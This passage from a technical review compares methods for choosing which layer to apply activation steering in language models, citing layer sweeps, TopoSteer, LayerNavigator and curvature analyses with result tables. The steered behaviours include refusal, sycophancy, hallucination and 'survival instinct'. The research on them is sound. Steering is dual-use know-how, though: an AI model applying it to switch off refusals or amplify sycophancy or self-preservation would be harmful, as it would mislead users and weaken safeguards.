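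Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing helps identify which layer to edit. They compared the tracing result for each fact with how well they could replace that fact by editing the feed-forward weights at different layers. Tracing gave no useful guidance, and they could overwrite a fact by changing weights far from where tracing had located it. They also tried several variants of the task, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In one variant, tracing results were somewhat related to editing success, but the layer they edited predicted success far better.

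This result is in one way more surprising than the gap between probing and steering, because tracing, unlike probing, tests what affects the model's answer. But the layer where restoring a state recovers the original answer isn't necessarily the layer where changing the weights best produces a different one.

### Sweeping every layer

The most dependable way to choose a steering layer is still to try them all. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested every layer of four instruction-tuned models on seven behaviours. These included refusing requests, agreeing with users to please them (sycophancy), making things up, and preferring smaller rewards now to larger ones later. The model chose between two answers, and the score was the probability it gave to the answer that showed the behaviour.

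In the first stage of the sweep, Raj steered at every layer with strengths of +1 and −1 to find the layer where the two results differed most. In the second stage, Raj tried eight strengths, from −2 to +2, at that layer and the four layers on each side. In a 32-layer model, the two stages usually cover 118 different combinations of layer and strength for each behaviour. Raj picked the layer with the largest combined effect in the two directions and fixed that choice before testing it on new questions.

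| Model | Layers | Best layers for the seven behaviours | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11 to 13 | 0.35 to 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12 to 16 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13 to 15 | 0.42 to 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17 to 19 | 0.63 to 0.70 |

The best layer for steering depended more on the model than on the behaviour. In Llama 2, it was layer 11 for survival instinct, 12 for sycophancy and 13 for the other five behaviours. Qwen's best layers were all deeper than those of any other model.

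Choosing the best of so many options hardly exaggerated the results. Across 109 chosen settings, steering raised the score by 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on new ones. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

A layer that works on two-way choices may still be wrong for ordinary use. Raj had a language model score free-form replies from 0 to 4 for three of the behaviours. The sycophancy score changed as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 in one direction and 2.77 in the other. The score for making things up rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both directions. The sweep also can't show whether a different layer would do less damage to other abilities, because layers were chosen only by their effect on behaviour. Raj limited that damage afterwards by adjusting the steering strength, using three benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. When a loss of up to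 three points was allowed on each benchmark, accuracy on a separate test of school maths problems still fell by about ten points on average.

### Rules drawn from earlier results

Wang and colleagues recommend steering at about 0.5 to 0.75 of a model's depth, which could save researchers from sweeping the layers of each new model. They chose this range after seeing the best layers in their own three models, and it fits Raj's independent sweeps poorly. Every best layer in Llama 2 and Mistral is earlier than 0.5, as is most of the range of best layers in Llama 3.1.

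The rule does hold for Qwen2.5 7B. Its best layers for steering were 17 to 19, and the best layers in Qwen2.5-Omni, whose language model is based on Qwen2.5, were 17 to 20. The two studies steered different behaviours and scored them differently, so the match suggests that a layer that works well in one model may also work well in a closely related one.

Reusing one model's steering layers in a less similar model can weaken the steering. Zhou and colleagues chose layers 5 to 7 for MDLM because those layers had steered it best, then used the same layers in SEDD to keep the comparison of objectives clean. They knew that layers 8 to 10 gave more than twice the swing in SEDD. Their choice was reasonable for comparing objectives, but layers 8 to 10 would have been better for controlling SEDD.

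### Geometry instead of a search

Another approach predicts the best layer from the examples that produced the steering vector, without steering the model. LayerNavigator, an earlier method, gives higher scores to layers where the two classes are well separated and the differences between paired examples point in the same direction. *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that can rank layers in the opposite order.

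At each layer, TopoSteer computes the difference between the hidden states of each pair of examples and treats these differences as points in space. It scores the layer by the total length of the minimum spanning tree that connects the points (the structural probe uses the same kind of tree to recover grammar), and chooses the layer with the longest tree. If three pairs have the differences (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 3), the tree's length is 1 + 2 = 3. If the differences are (5, 0), (5, 1) and (5, 3), the length is still 3, although the average difference, which is the steering vector, is much larger.

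The score therefore measures how much the pairs vary around their average. It depends on the size of the average only indirectly, because the method first rescales the hidden states. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the variation grows while the class means stay fixed, TopoSteer's score rises and the separation between classes falls. Their proof explains why the two methods disagree, but not why a layer with more varied differences should be better to steer.

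They tested the method on six personality traits in five models, with about 700 pairs of examples to make each vector and 100 questions to test it. The scores are the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that matches the trait, when steering a single layer:

| Model | No steering | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
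| Llama 3 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

The last column shows a variant that scales every difference to the same length before scoring. In the two largest Qwen models, no method beat a random layer by even half a point.

Nguyen and colleagues also steered two and three layers at once, giving 15 comparisons between TopoSteer and LayerNavigator. They count ten wins for TopoSteer, but they use the better of its two versions in each comparison, which someone who has to pick a version in advance can't do. The standard version alone won seven, lost seven and tied one.

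The main comparison doesn't include a plain sweep. The closest method it includes is W2S-Multi, which learns from trial steering on labelled prompts and then chooses layers separately for each new prompt. W2S-Multi averaged 81.3 per cent and took 15.9 minutes for all six traits, while TopoSteer averaged 78.9 per cent and took 8.4 minutes.

Steering at late layers can sometimes work. For conscientiousness in Qwen2.5 3B, the direction-only version selected layers 33 to 35, at the very end of this 36-layer model, and scored 84.9 per cent, while LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23 and scored 51.6 per cent. The task required only a yes or no, and a late change may be enough for that even if it can't set the tone of a whole reply.

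### Curvature

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi et al., 2026) studies how sensitive the model is to changes in the steering vector by measuring the curvature of a loss. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to a word showing the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. Small changes to the vector have large, erratic effects in "sharp" directions and small, consistent effects in "flat" ones.

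Suppose the curvature is 100 along the first direction and 1 along the second, and the steering vector is (0.1, 1). The first component accounts for only 1 per cent of the vector's squared length but half of its curvature, because 100 × 0.1² = 1 and 1 × 1² = 1. Setting it to zero gives (0, 1), which points almost the same way and has about half the curvature.

The researchers tested this on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Steering along only the sharp part of the vector pushed 53 to 100 per cent of inputs the wrong way, depending on the model, task and layer. With that part removed, the vector worked better than the ordinary one in all 25 tests on generated text. They also report that on three of the four tasks, the ordinary vector steered in the wrong direction at most layers. Someone who tries only positive steering strengths could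 therefore reject a layer that works well with a negative one.

Azizi and colleagues say that the flat part of the vector also identifies the best layer for each task. But they tested only three layers per model and task, so their experiments can't show whether curvature would identify the best layer out of all 28 or 32. Measuring curvature takes about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics processor, or roughly 21 minutes for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B.
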